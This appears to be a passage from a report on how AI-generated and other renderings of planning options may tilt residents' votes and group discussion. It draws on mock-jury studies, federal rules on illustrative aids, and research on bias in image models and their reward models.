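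The nature park gives a partial test. Scientists, who knew most about the ecology, gained no confidence from the renderings, as one would expect, but neither did members of the public, who presumably knew least. Many of them said that the written summaries had helped them most, and some asked for more explanation. People may need some knowledge to use a picture, and the effect may fade once they know the subject well. That would fit the planners' large gain, but Hadar Ben-Asher couldn't randomly assign people to professions, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Bünzli and Eppler used imaginary cities and leave open whether pictures of people's own towns would move them more or make them feel more manipulated.

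The studies also differed in how many options they depicted. Dubey and colleagues showed only the future that the bill was meant to bring about and found more support for the bill, while Hadar Ben-Asher showed both futures and found no overall shift towards intervention. Pictures of both options could plausibly balance each other out, at least partly. But the studies' methods could also explain the difference, since Dubey and colleagues used AI pictures and a two-minute survey, while Hadar Ben-Asher used measured renderings and an audience made up mostly of professionals. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the proposals and the style of picture the same and change only whether people see one option or all of them.

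## Whether discussion corrects or strengthens the effect

A picture that changes few minds can still change the result of a group vote. Suppose each resident has a 50% chance of choosing the car-free square over the parking proposal, and a picture that everyone sees raises that chance to 56%. The table shows how often the square would win a majority if residents otherwise voted independently.

| Number of voters | Without the picture | With the picture |
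|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 9 | 50% | 64% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% |
| 101 | 50% | 89% |
| 1,001 | 50% | over 99.9% |

With *n* voters who each choose the square with probability *p*, the chance that it gets exactly *k* votes is

*C*(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above half of *n* gives the chance of a majority. As the number of voters grows, the square's share of the vote settles closer to 56%, so parking has less and less chance of winning by luck.

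### Why a shared push does not average out

People often trust large groups because individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose a nursery will deliver trees 5 metres tall, and residents' guesses are off by about 2 metres, some too high and others too low. The average of 100 guesses will typically be about 20 centimetres off, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. Now suppose all 100 residents see a picture with much taller trees, and each person's guess goes up by 3 metres. The average will be about 3 metres too high, and asking another thousand people who have seen the picture won't bring it down.

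The table is for an evenly divided town. If only 40% would choose the square without the picture, a six-point push raises the square's chance of winning among 101 voters from about 2% to about 21%. At 30% support, the push makes almost no difference.

Residents' votes aren't fully independent either, since residents read the same local paper and talk to the same neighbours. Suppose such influences typically move the town's support for the square up or down by about five points. With the picture, the square then has an 80% chance of winning among 101 voters, compared with 89% if their votes were independent. Even in a huge electorate, the chance stays below about 89%.

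A picture may also affect only undecided people, but their votes can be enough to change the result. If 80 of the 101 residents have made up their minds and split evenly, a six-point push among the other 21 still gives the square about a 71% chance of winning.

The six-point figure is invented, though it is not far above the four or five votes in 100 that photorealism might have changed in the study of car-free American streets. All these calculations also leave out the effect of residents talking before they vote.

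### How talking could correct a tilt

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, but one person who notices it might correct it. Suppose each resident has a 5% chance of noticing that the picture of the parking proposal shows no moving traffic. In a ballot without discussion, anyone who notices can change only their own vote. At a meeting of 25 people, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them notices, and if that person speaks up, all 25 can take the traffic into account. A shared error is more dangerous in a larger group, but the group is also more likely to include someone who notices it.

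Residents also know different things. The baker knows when the delivery vans come, a wheelchair user knows which kerb is too high, and an older neighbour remembers where the square floods. This information may not appear in either picture, but a group that shares it can judge the proposals better than any one member could.

Some facts are more likely to come up than others, though. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 10% chance of mentioning it. If all 25 people have seen the shade in the picture, the chance that somebody brings it up is 93%. If only the baker knows about the vans, the chance is 10%. Before the general discussion, whoever runs the meeting could narrow the gap by asking each person what the pictures leave out.

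### How talking could strengthen it

When a group is shown a picture of an option, discussion can turn into a list of changes to the picture. For example, someone asks for another bench, someone else wants the trees further from the shops, and after half an hour nobody has mentioned a weekend closure, an option that has no picture. The group hasn't rejected the closure, but nobody has had a reason to return to it because there was no picture of it.

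Copying can make the picture less important to the result, because fewer people's judgements count and luck matters more. Suppose the first three speakers at a meeting of 25 honestly say which proposal they prefer, and the other 22 go along with the majority of the three. With the same six-point push, the square wins about 59% of the time, compared with 73% when everyone votes independently.

But copying also turns a two-to-one split among the first three speakers into a vote of 24 to 1. The result looks much more certain than it is, and someone who has noticed the missing traffic may keep quiet. Copying can also strengthen the picture's effect on the vote if the first speakers are the people it affects most. Suppose the chair asks for reactions as soon as the picture appears, when each speaker has a 70% chance of favouring the square. If the others then copy the majority of the first three,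 the square wins 78% of the time.

### Planning workshops with and without pictures

Researchers have rarely compared planning workshops that use pictures with workshops that don't. Tobias, Buser and Buchecker (2016) did so in *Does real-time visualization support local stakeholders in developing landscape visions?*, with four workshops in which local people developed ideas for their landscape in 2030. One group had its ideas drawn by hand as it talked, another used town-planning software, a third used mapping and 3D programs together, and the fourth used no visualisation. Afterwards, everyone filled in a standard questionnaire.

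Tobias and colleagues found that the pictures consistently but only moderately helped people imagine the future landscape. The pictures gave participants a better common basis for discussion but did little to inspire new ideas. Participants also thought the pictures influenced the discussion too much, because it came to focus on visual matters. Hand drawings seemed particularly useful for looking more than fifteen years ahead.

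Each technique had only one workshop, so a talkative group or a good facilitator could explain any difference between the techniques. The participants were also developing ideas rather than choosing between proposals, so the questionnaire can't show whether pictures would have changed a vote. Still, their complaint fits the worry that a picture can become the group's reference point. In the town, a resident who wanted to talk about the cost of maintenance might struggle to get others to discuss it. The participants' awareness of the problem is somewhat encouraging, although reporting it in a questionnaire after the workshop was too late to help the group.

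The Montréal workshop shows how a detail that an image model added can become part of a group's plans. Over about three hours, the five groups wrote some 440 requests, and the model made four images for each. Mushkani and colleagues report that a wooden bench sometimes appeared when the request hadn't mentioned wood, and that participants then asked for a "wooden bench" in later requests.

Mushkani and colleagues count this as a creative benefit, and it may well be, since people can adopt a good idea from any source. But someone who read only the later requests would think residents had come up with the bench. If the model had added a fountain, a group could have grown attached to it before anyone asked what it would cost.

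Groups also had trouble with ideas that the model couldn't draw. One participant said that a request for wheelchair-friendly benches "just created random wheelchairs everywhere". The model seldom got the slope of a ramp or the space beside a bench right. French speakers often switched to English because the model handled it better, and groups sometimes settled for simpler words when describing local features. Ideas that were hard to describe or draw may have received less attention, though the study didn't measure that.

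The architects and planners sometimes warned their groups not to assume that an attractive scene was feasible. Discussion can correct a group in this way, but the organisers had made sure that every group included someone able to give such a warning, and an ordinary residents' meeting might not include anyone who could. In a separate interview, one professional worried that "an infinity of images can create expectations too high".

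Workshop participants could mark images they liked with a heart, and they asked for a way to rank or reject images by group vote instead of relying on informal agreement. Private votes would make it harder to copy the first speaker. But the workshop had no comparison group without AI images and no final vote, so we can't tell from it whether discussion reduced the images' influence.

### Mock juries and computer animations

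Experiments with mock juries are closer to the town's vote because participants have to reach a verdict. In one of the earliest, Kassin and Dunn (1997) asked people to decide whether a man had fallen from a roof or jumped. According to The Psychologist, the body lay either 5–10 feet or 20–25 feet from the edge, and a computer animation supported or contradicted this physical evidence. The animation helped people follow the physical evidence when it matched, but could lead them to the opposite conclusion when it didn't.

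Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006) found that animations were more persuasive than diagrams in a case about a plane crash but not in one about a car accident, perhaps because people know more about cars. In both this study and Kassin and Dunn's, the mock jurors answered alone.

*The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making* (Norris, 2014) reviews this research and cites other experiments in which an animation's colour or angle of view affected judgements. Norris also describes a theory that one very compelling piece of evidence can settle a juror's opinion so firmly that later testimony doesn't change it. If a picture did this to residents, pointing out its mistakes during the discussion would come too late. But Norris cautions that mock jurors have no real responsibility for the verdict, and that in a real trial lawyers can challenge an animation and judges give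 jurors instructions.

In *Seeing is believing; or is it?*, Bennett, Leibman and Fetter (1999) had mock jurors deliberate after watching a four-hour video based on a real trial in Indiana. A sixteen-year-old had pulled out of a side road and collided with a food company's truck. Her side's expert said that if the truck had slowed to the recommended 40 miles per hour, it would have missed her by about 62 feet. In one version of the video, he showed this with seven computer simulations lasting about two minutes in total. In the other, he used an aerial photograph, a chart and a spoken explanation.

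The jurors were 525 business students, who formed 83 juries of six or seven people and deliberated for up to two hours. Forty-five juries had seen the simulations and 38 had not. Each jury set the damages and divided the fault among the driver, the truck company and the state, which was responsible for the junction. In a second study, 104 people watched the video only as far as the expert's testimony and then divided the fault on their own.

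| Average result | With simulations | Without simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Juries: truck company's share of the fault | 17.2% | 21.2% |
| Juries: company's and state's share | 36.2% | 37.3% |
| Juries: total damages | $3.64 million | $3.32 million |
| People alone: truck company's share of the fault | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| People alone: company's and state's share | 60.2% | 57.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The simulations were meant to show that the truck company's driver could have avoided the crash, but juries that saw them blamed the company slightly less. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the results are compatible with anything from a 12-point fall in the company's share of the blame to a 4-point rise. A large effect in the intended direction is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

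After seeing the simulations, people who decided alone blamed the company about four points more, while the juries blamed it four points less. Both differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that discussion cancelled the effect. People in the second study also never heard the defence's evidence, so discussion was not the only difference between the studies.

The juries that saw the simulations also heard a dispute about them that the other juries didn't. The defence lawyer wrongly said that the simulated truck had missed the car by only two feet, and the other lawyer denied it. The dispute may have weakened the simulations' effect, much as opponents at a town meeting might weaken a picture's effect by attacking it, fairly or not. Bennett and colleagues report dividing the students into juries at random, but they don't report choosing at random which students saw which version.

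Of the jurors who saw the simulations, 38% agreed that they had personally blamed the company more because of them, but only 23% agreed that their jury had. Discussion may have diluted what jurors privately thought, or jurors may have misjudged what influenced the rest of the jury. The lawyer who used the same simulations in the real trial had concluded from interviews with jurors that the simulations decided the case.

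Bennett and colleagues suggest that most jurors drive and could picture the accident from a clear explanation. That would fit the contrast between the plane crash and the car accident. The implication for the town is less clear, because residents know the square well but have never seen it without cars. The simulations also took two minutes of a four-hour trial, whereas pictures may be on display throughout a residents' meeting.

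General research on juries gives mixed evidence about whether discussion corrects outside influences. Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999. Pretrial publicity and inadmissible evidence, which jurors are supposed to ignore, were among the factors that consistently affected jury decisions. If deliberation reliably removed such influences, they should have had little effect on these juries.

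On the other hand, juries that deliberate still respond to good evidence. *A Jury of One* draws on a post-trial survey of about 3,500 jurors in four large American courts. Both individual votes and jury verdicts depended heavily on the strength of the evidence.

A group can also decide against its members' first impressions. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, four mock juries discussed a case that involved models of human bones. Two juries convicted the defendant and two acquitted her, all unanimously. In one of the juries that acquitted, three members said they personally thought she was guilty, but they voted to acquit because they thought there wasn't enough evidence to convict. One of them remarked that "we went against our actually natural instincts".

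The study's four juries are too few to show how the models affected the verdicts. But the law's high standard of proof gave the jurors a reason to overrule their impressions. Residents have no such standard and may vote for the square just because they like how it looks. The chair of a meeting could introduce a weaker standard by asking, whenever someone gives a reason for a choice, whether it comes from the written proposal or only from the picture.

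### How American federal courts treat illustrative aids

Since December 2024, a rule of evidence in American federal courts has let lawyers use pictures to explain a case but has usually kept those pictures out of the jury room. Glover, Patel and Yu (2025), in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, write that the rule set the first standards for such aids.

An illustrative aid is a diagram, model or animation that helps jurors understand the evidence or an argument but isn't evidence. *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids (2024)* lets a judge allow an aid unless the danger that it will unfairly prejudice, confuse or mislead the jury, or waste time, substantially outweighs its usefulness. Jurors can't have the aid while they deliberate unless all parties agree or the judge finds a good reason. The aid must go into the trial record when practicable.

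A committee report to the Judicial Conference (2023), the body that oversees policy for the federal courts, explains these choices. Aids stay out of the jury room because they aren't evidence. If a judge lets one in, the judge must tell the jury that it isn't evidence when a party asks. Putting aids in the record lets a higher court review them. The committee had also proposed that lawyers show their aids to the other side in advance, but dropped this after many lawyers objected that it would be a burden.

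Telling people that a picture isn't evidence may not stop it from influencing their judgment. *Effects of Computer-Generated Visual Evidence on Mock Jurors' Legal Judgments* (Park and Lee, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants who saw visual evidence held the defendant more liable than those who only read about the case. They did so even though they could tell illustrative evidence from the kind that counts as proof. This resembles the finding that people can know a video is fake and still let it influence them.

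The town could borrow the rule about the jury room. The written proposals and the surveyor's plan would be the evidence, and the AI pictures would be aids. The chair would show the pictures at the start, answer questions about them, and take them down before the discussion, leaving the text and the plan on the wall. People might then find it easier to talk about deliveries or the weekend closure. But someone would need the picture back to show that it omits the bus stop, so the chair should be able to bring it out on request, along with the original photograph.

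It is unclear whether this would reduce the tilt. The committee kept aids out of the jury room because of their legal status, and its report doesn't cite experiments on how they affect deliberation. Under the rule, judges weigh the dangers of each aid, but the tilt in the town may come from a difference between two pictures that are both acceptable. The rule also doesn't require the two sides to have aids of equal quality.

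### An experiment that would settle more

None of these studies randomly gave groups different AI pictures of the same options and then recorded the groups' votes. Bennett and colleagues came closest in method, since they changed the depiction and let juries decide. A better experiment would apply that method to the subject of the Montréal workshop, which was the closest to this report's.

All participants would read the same two proposals and vote privately. Researchers would then randomly give each group one of two sets of pictures, one flattering the car-free square and the other the parking proposal, and everyone would vote privately again. Half the groups would discuss the choice for thirty minutes. People in the other groups would consider it alone for the same time with the same pictures, because opinions might change over time even without discussion. Everyone would then vote privately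 a third time, and the groups that had talked would also make a joint decision.

*Diverging Decisions?*, a 2025 study of mock juries, followed a similar sequence. Each juror gave a verdict and a confidence rating, the jury then had thirty minutes to reach a unanimous verdict, and afterwards the jurors answered questions individually again.

The main measure would be the gap in support for the square between people who saw different sets of pictures. This gap should shrink more in groups that talked than among people who thought alone if discussion corrects the pictures' effect, and grow if discussion strengthens it. Recordings of the discussions could help explain the result by showing how often someone pointed out a missing detail and how the others responded. Adding the weekend closure as an option without a picture would show whether groups forget it.

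Such an experiment could use only slightly more groups than the 83 juries Bennett and colleagues used. Suppose one set of pictures gives each person a 56% chance of choosing the square and the other a 44% chance. If discussion neither weakened nor strengthened this effect, groups of nine would choose the square about 64% of the time with the first set and 36% with the second. About 90 groups, or roughly 800 people, would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

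Testing whether discussion halves the effect is harder. Using the joint decisions alone, researchers would need well over a thousand groups. They would need fewer if they also used the private votes, because they could compare each person's choice before and after the discussion, but they would have to account for group members influencing one another.

Some groups could also use the image model during the discussion. One resident might correct the sunny picture by asking for one of the square on a wet November evening. But the new picture could also contain a fountain nobody asked for, and the recordings would show whether the group questioned the fountain or started planning around it.

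## Where an image model introduces a tilt

A generated picture can include details nobody asked for, such as a fountain, sunshine or full-grown trees, and these can enter at several stages. Suppose the planning office uploads its photograph of the square, taken on a grey morning, and writes, "Show this square without cars, with stone paving and twelve trees." It makes a similar request for the parking proposal. Both pictures depend on the wording of the request, any software that rewrites it, the scenes that were common in the model's training pictures, the human ratings used in its later training, and whoever picks one picture out of several.

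### The request and its rewriting

The office can tilt the pictures through the wording of its prompts. If it asks for a "lively" car-free square but only for "a parking area with forty spaces", it will probably get a crowd only in the first picture, although neither proposal promises one. The model fills in any details the prompt leaves out. Mushkani and colleagues report that participants at the Montréal workshop tried adding instructions to exclude overhead views and futuristic styles, presumably because the model kept producing them.

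A language model may then rewrite the request, as happens automatically in OpenAI's image generation tool. In the documentation's example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The language model adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and specifies "a warm, heartwarming style". A heartwarming style would help the car-free square more than the car park. The tool returns the rewritten text with the picture, so the office can at least read what the language model added.

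Rewriting a request before generating a picture can improve or worsen the result. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that image systems built around a language model produced more demographically skewed pictures than other systems, and examined their built-in instructions to expand requests as a possible cause. *POET* (2025) found that rewriting requests to make pictures more beautiful sometimes weakened the match between picture and request. But *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) found that rewriting requests with language models produced more varied, less biased pictures, though detailed requests sometimes led to results the user hadn't intended.

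### Typical scenes

The model fills in whatever the request leaves open, largely from what was common in its training pictures. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025), in *AI's Blind Spots*, asked two image models for 150 street photographs of each American state, each state capital and simply "USA". The "USA" pictures mostly showed big-city streets. One model's "USA" pictures were most like its pictures of New Jersey and least like those of Hawaii. Both models could draw deserts and mountain towns when the request named the right state, but they didn't do so by default.

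The two image models depicted small places less accurately. One gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre, three small US state capitals, European-looking buildings, and the other gave Olympia, Washington, something like ancient Greek architecture. The most likely reason is that similar names are better known from other places.

Giving the model a photograph of the town's square keeps the image from looking like Manhattan, but the model still has to invent the people in it. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion XL, the older model that the Montréal workshop used. The researchers generated many portraits for each of 40 jobs and social roles, then merged each set into one composite face. Software classified only six of the 40 composites as women. If the model fills the car-free square with young men, an older woman may conclude that the square isn't meant for her, although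 the proposal doesn't specify who will use it.

### How training on ratings adds sunshine

Many image models then go through further training on what people like. Raters see two pictures made from the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which gives each picture *x* a score *r*(*x*). The scores should predict the choices:

P(raters prefer *x* to *y*) = σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

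Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Pictures with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a picture a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead an 88% chance. (The score also depends on the request, which the formula leaves out for simplicity.) Training adjusts *r* to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

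Suppose raters compare many pairs of street scenes that fit the request equally well, and they choose the sunny scene over the grey one 60% of the time. To predict this, *r* has to score the sunny scene higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Nobody asked the raters about the weather, but the reward model produces a single score, and everything they like adds to it.

The developers then train the image model to make pictures with a high *r*. They usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from what the model produced before. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is a model that produces each picture with a probability proportional to

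(old probability) × e^(*r*(*x*)/β)

If half the pictures were sunny before training and nothing else differs, 60% will be sunny afterwards when β is 1, 88% when β is 0.2, and 98% when β is 0.1. The raters preferred the grey picture in four comparisons out of ten, but a model trained with a weak penalty hardly ever produces one.

Greenery and cheerful people work the same way if raters like them. The request for the parking proposal neither mentions new trees nor rules them out, so drawing a few raises *r* while the picture still matches the request just as well. The model can't check whether the council has budgeted for them.

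Several small preferences can together outweigh an explicit instruction. Suppose the office asks for a grey afternoon, and a picture that ignores this loses one point. Sunshine alone adds only 0.4 points, which doesn't make up for the loss. But if the sunny picture also has greener leaves and happier people, each adding another 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher than the picture the office asked for.

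### What researchers have measured in reward models

The best evidence concerns faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 47 people ranked sets of four faces. The participants believed that AI had made all the faces, but half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality. The bias was stronger when they were told to follow their aesthetic preference.

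Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits, changing one of 40 features at a time, and recorded how five reward models scored the results. Attractiveness was the feature most strongly correlated with the score in four of the five models.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether reward models judge pictures by the request when it calls for something unattractive, such as dim light, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. They gave each model such a request and two pictures, usually only one of which had the requested qualities. The table shows both studies.

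| Reward model | Correlation between score and attractiveness of a face | How often it preferred the picture that better fitted an unlovely request |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. BLIP, which matches pictures with text and has no training on preferences, got 96.5% right, so the requests weren't too hard to understand. HPSv3 was also biased towards cheerfulness. When the request was for an angry face, it scored the angry version above the happy one only 19% of the time.

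The evidence on sunlight is thinner. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied inpainting, which the planning office would use, and found that the reward model HPSv2 gave higher scores to pictures with bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours. One inpainting model trained on those scores produced pictures that were far too bright, while another produced pleasant ones, so the same reward model can distort some models' pictures more than others'.

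These biases do affect the generated pictures. Mannering and colleagues asked an image model for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the starting noise in 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score, which was supposed to reward a better match with the request. The faces' average attractiveness, as estimated by software on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on pictures of people at work, with requests that didn't mention race. After the researchers raised the pictures' scores from HPS, an earlier reward model in the same family, software classified as White 89% of the people who had not looked White at the start. With ImageReward, the figure was 76%. The paper also found that reward models scored men higher in jobs that men mostly do, and women higher in jobs that women mostly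 do. Reward models therefore seem to favour typical images as well as attractive ones, which would reinforce the typical scenes from the earlier training.

None of these experiments tested pictures of town squares, and most steered small, openly available image models. Pushing one picture towards a higher score may also have a stronger effect than ordinary training. Guo, Qian and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image could make unattractive pictures well. The planning office could therefore probably get a convincing picture of a wet November evening, and the bigger risk is that it won't think to ask for one.

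### Picking one picture out of several

OpenAI's system returns one picture per request by default, but users can ask for several, and most people will keep the one they like best. Suppose 40% of the model's pictures of the square are sunny. If the office asks for four pictures of the car-free square and takes a sunny one whenever there is one, it has an 87% chance of showing that proposal in sunshine. If it accepts the first picture of the parking proposal, the chance is 40%. This difference arises without any retouching, and the employee who chose may sincerely think they picked the clearest picture.

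Software can also choose among pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that developers use reward models both to select the best of several pictures and to filter the pictures an image model learns from, so the same preference can enter the system more than once.

Elgendy and Mall (2026), in *From Pixels to Policy*, built a planning tool that edits street photographs by inpainting and discards results that look unrealistic or impractical. It then ranks the rest by how much they raise a predicted score for a quality such as safety, beauty or liveliness. The tool offers planners several candidates and leaves the decision to them, which is a sensible way to look for ideas. But a picture selected for looking lively will probably make the street seem livelier than it would be. If a council put that picture on a ballot beside one that hadn't been selected this way, it would tilt the vote towards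 the option it shows.

### Why the same model treats proposals unequally

The model draws some changes much better than others, so its pictures can favour one proposal over another. Even if it made every proposal look better by the same amount, the pictures would still favour change over the present square.

*How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (Tang and Law, 2026) tested 250 small changes to photographs of 50 streets in five cities, allowing up to five attempts at each. A language model checked whether each edit was realistic, stayed in the right area and showed the intended change, and 177 passed. The success rate was 77% for maintenance such as cleaning surfaces and removing litter, but 30% for repairing street lights. Of the 73 failures, 45 showed no visible change where there should have been one, and 25 changed something elsewhere in the scene. In one, a request to repaint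 a worn pedestrian crossing produced a new crossing in the foreground.

So a proposal to clean the square would usually get a convincing picture, while a proposal to mend its lamps might get one with no apparent change. Tang and Law didn't test why. Some changes may be rare in the training pictures, and a mended lamp may hardly show in a daytime photograph.

Unusual local features are probably also at a disadvantage. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that when a request is vague and contains unknown terms, the image generator Midjourney may fall back on a narrow range of familiar images. This favors the car-free square, because stone paving with trees is a common subject for photographers. The weekend closure is harder to depict, because the image needs removable bollards, a sign with the hours, and some way of showing that the cars come back on Monday.

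Even perfectly drawn images would treat the options unequally in another way, because a picture shows only what is visible from one spot. The picture with the twelve trees leaves out the longer drive for someone who now parks by the pharmacy and the delivery vans on the next street. The parking proposal has the opposite problem, since its main drawback, forty cars, fills the foreground, while its main benefit, ten fewer minutes spent looking for a space, can't be seen.

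Software that scores streets by their appearance has the same blind spot. Tang and Law ran their successful edits through a model that predicts how safe a street looks on a scale from 0 to 10. Added greenery raised the score by 0.65 on average. Although other research links lighting to feeling safe, repaired lighting lowered the score by 0.23, a change that could be due to chance. Tang and Law suspect that the model had simply learned to associate greenery with safety. A tool that ranked designs by this score would favor greenery over lighting, even for people who are afraid to walk home in the dark.

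The present square is probably at the greatest disadvantage, because residents see it in the office's grey photograph, while the proposals come from a model trained to produce pleasing images. Guo, Qian and colleagues used 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, grain and odd exposure, and had an AI generate a clean picture of the same content for each. They then used HPSv3 to score how well each picture fitted a description that included the photograph's style. The AI pictures scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15.

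People's rankings show the same pattern. Mannering and colleagues used participants' rankings to simulate a contest between less attractive real faces and more attractive AI-generated ones, scored with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The AI faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. These results may not apply to images of a public square, especially since residents have seen the real square in better weather. Still, the more attractive AI faces also won, by about 117 points, among participants told to judge image quality.

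### Wrong house, wrong eagle

A picture can also simply be wrong, whether or not the mistake changes anyone's vote.

On 3 August 2026, the developer Tim Longden showed neighbours in Dorchester, Boston, his plan to replace a vacant single-family house at 59 Gibson Street with a four-storey building of 14 flats. Daniel (2026) reports in *Ooops! Developer blames AI mapping for showing wrong house at abutter's meeting* that Longden's slides showed the house next door, number 63, a "three-decker" with flats on three floors. Hiep Chu, an officer of the local civic association, told him, "I think you have the wrong home." Other neighbours and the official running the meeting agreed. Longden apologised, said he had used AI and it had not mapped the site as he wanted, and started over.

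Discussion corrected this error quickly because anyone who knew the street could recognise the house. Neighbours would have found it much harder to show that a picture of the right house had unusually flattering light. It isn't clear whom the error would have helped if nobody had noticed. A four-storey building looks only slightly taller than a three-decker, which favours the developer, but demolishing three flats sounds worse than demolishing an empty house on an overgrown lot. The developer lost trust, and one neighbour asked how he could be so sure about demolishing the wrong house. The neighbours mainly objected to the project itself, because of the building's size and the lack of parking.

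The difficulty in Glasgow was that the picture had no fixed design to match. According to STV News' *Planners grant permission for AI-generated mural for listed building*, the city's planners approved a mural in January 2026 based on an application with an AI-made "artist's impression". It showed a worker in a flat cap, a steam train, wind turbines and a bald eagle, which isn't native to Scotland. Some of the animals had malformed heads. The director of the company behind the mural then told STV News that the image "will have nothing to do with the mural" when it is finished, and that the artist would follow it only loosely.

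If so, it is hard to call the eagle an error, because no final design shows which bird belongs there. Nobody can measure a tilt either, because that requires showing the same proposal in a different way, and here the picture was most of the proposal. The planners approved a theme of Scotland's energy heritage and renewable power, along with an image that the artist is free to abandon. To avoid this, a town has to write down its proposals before anyone draws them.

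### What each method leaves to the model

The planning office could generate the whole picture from text, but it can limit the AI's choices by giving it more to work from. It could use inpainting on its photograph, or build a measured 3D model of each proposal and have the AI turn a view of it into a realistic image.

| Method | What the office can fix | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
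| Free generation from text | Whatever the request says, if the model follows it | The shape of the square, the surrounding buildings, the viewpoint and everything else |
| Inpainting a photograph | The viewpoint, and everything outside the edited area if the office pastes the edit back into the original | The size of the trees, the materials, the people and the light within the edited area |
| AI picture based on a measured 3D model | The viewpoint, and the position and size of everything in the 3D model | The materials, the weather and any people, unless the request specifies them |

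*Designing streetscapes from street-view imagery using diffusion models* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 32,000 street images from Chicago and Orlando to compare pictures generated from text alone with pictures generated from the same kind of text plus a mask showing where the road should go. The mask improved the match in layout by 23.7% in Orlando and 46.4% in Chicago. When the text and the mask conflicted, the model followed the mask.

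A road mask contains much less information than a 3D model, but the result suggests that the office should draw the kerbs instead of describing them. It also suggests that a mask drawn a metre out would probably override a correct description.

A prompt can specify an image's layout and still leave its mood to the model. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* includes a sample request for turning a drawing into a photorealistic image. It asks the model to preserve the exact layout, proportions and perspective and to add nothing new, but also to choose realistic materials and lighting. If the office used that wording, the twelve trees could appear in the right places at the right height, but the model would still choose the light, and its training may have biased it toward sunshine.

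The guide warns that repeated edits can also alter details the user meant to keep. A renderer without generative AI avoids this problem, but then a designer chooses the weather, and the designers in Sheffield and Dublin nearly always chose sunshine too.

Explorable scenes made by AI would leave more to the model, because it also has to invent what lies around the corner. *Precise Editing and Flexible Referencing for Interactable Worlds* (2026) demonstrates a research system that changes such scenes on request. In one demonstration, one request gives a wet winter street a golden glow, and the next covers its trees in pink cherry blossom. None of the demonstrations is a consultation, but if residents explored the town's square this way, they would need to know which streets came from the survey and which the model had made up.

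A measured 3D model therefore protects better against error than against tilt. It would have put the right house on the slide in Dorchester if someone had entered the right address. But it doesn't determine whether the square is shown at noon in May or on a wet evening in November. That depends on the planning office's instructions or, if they don't specify, on the image model.

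## How to measure whether a set of depictions is tilted

The shopkeepers may complain that the office's picture of the car-free square is too pretty. Everyone can see the sunshine, but they disagree about whether it changes votes, and studying the picture longer won't settle that. The office needs a definition of an untilted set of pictures and a way to check its own set against that definition.

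An AI that tries to depict options fairly could treat them alike while making the pictures (equal inputs), make the finished pictures alike in measurable ways (equal picture properties), or aim for pictures that lead people to the choices they would make if they knew the real options (equal effect).

### Where each standard fails

Equal inputs is the easiest standard to check. The office uses one request template and one photograph, allows the same number of attempts for each proposal, and keeps a log to prove it. But the model may still draw one proposal much better than another. Tang and Law allowed up to five attempts at every edit, and got convincing pictures of cleaning and maintenance far more often than of repaired street lights. A town choosing between cleaner paving and working lamps could follow the same procedure for both and get one attractive picture and one that shows no change.

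One standard is that the pictures should have equal properties. Someone measures the brightness, greenery, people, traffic, viewpoint and level of finish in each picture, and the office adjusts the pictures until they match. This would expose a difference in finish, but a car-free square should show fewer cars than a car park. Giving both pictures the same number of cars would mean either adding cars to a square that bans them or emptying the car park, and either change would misinform residents. Matching the greenery would also misinform them, since only one proposal includes the twelve trees.

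A better version compares each picture with its own proposal first. Suppose parking counts suggest 30 of the 40 spaces would be full on an ordinary afternoon, and the picture shows 10 cars. The car-free picture correctly shows none. The parking picture is 20 cars short, which probably makes that proposal look better than it should. The difference of 10 cars between the two pictures isn't a problem. For details that neither proposal affects, such as the weather, the pictures should match.

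The equal-effect standard is closest to the definition of tilt, because it concerns choices. A set of pictures passes if people who see it choose as they would with full knowledge of the real options. But a set can also pass because two errors cancel out. Oversized trees might gain the square six votes in 100, while leaving out cars might gain parking the same number. The result would be right, but someone who voted for the square because of its shade would get saplings. The office could even meet the standard deliberately, by adding false drizzle to a picture to offset a false crowd. Also, nobody has full knowledge of the real options before the vote, because they haven't been built.

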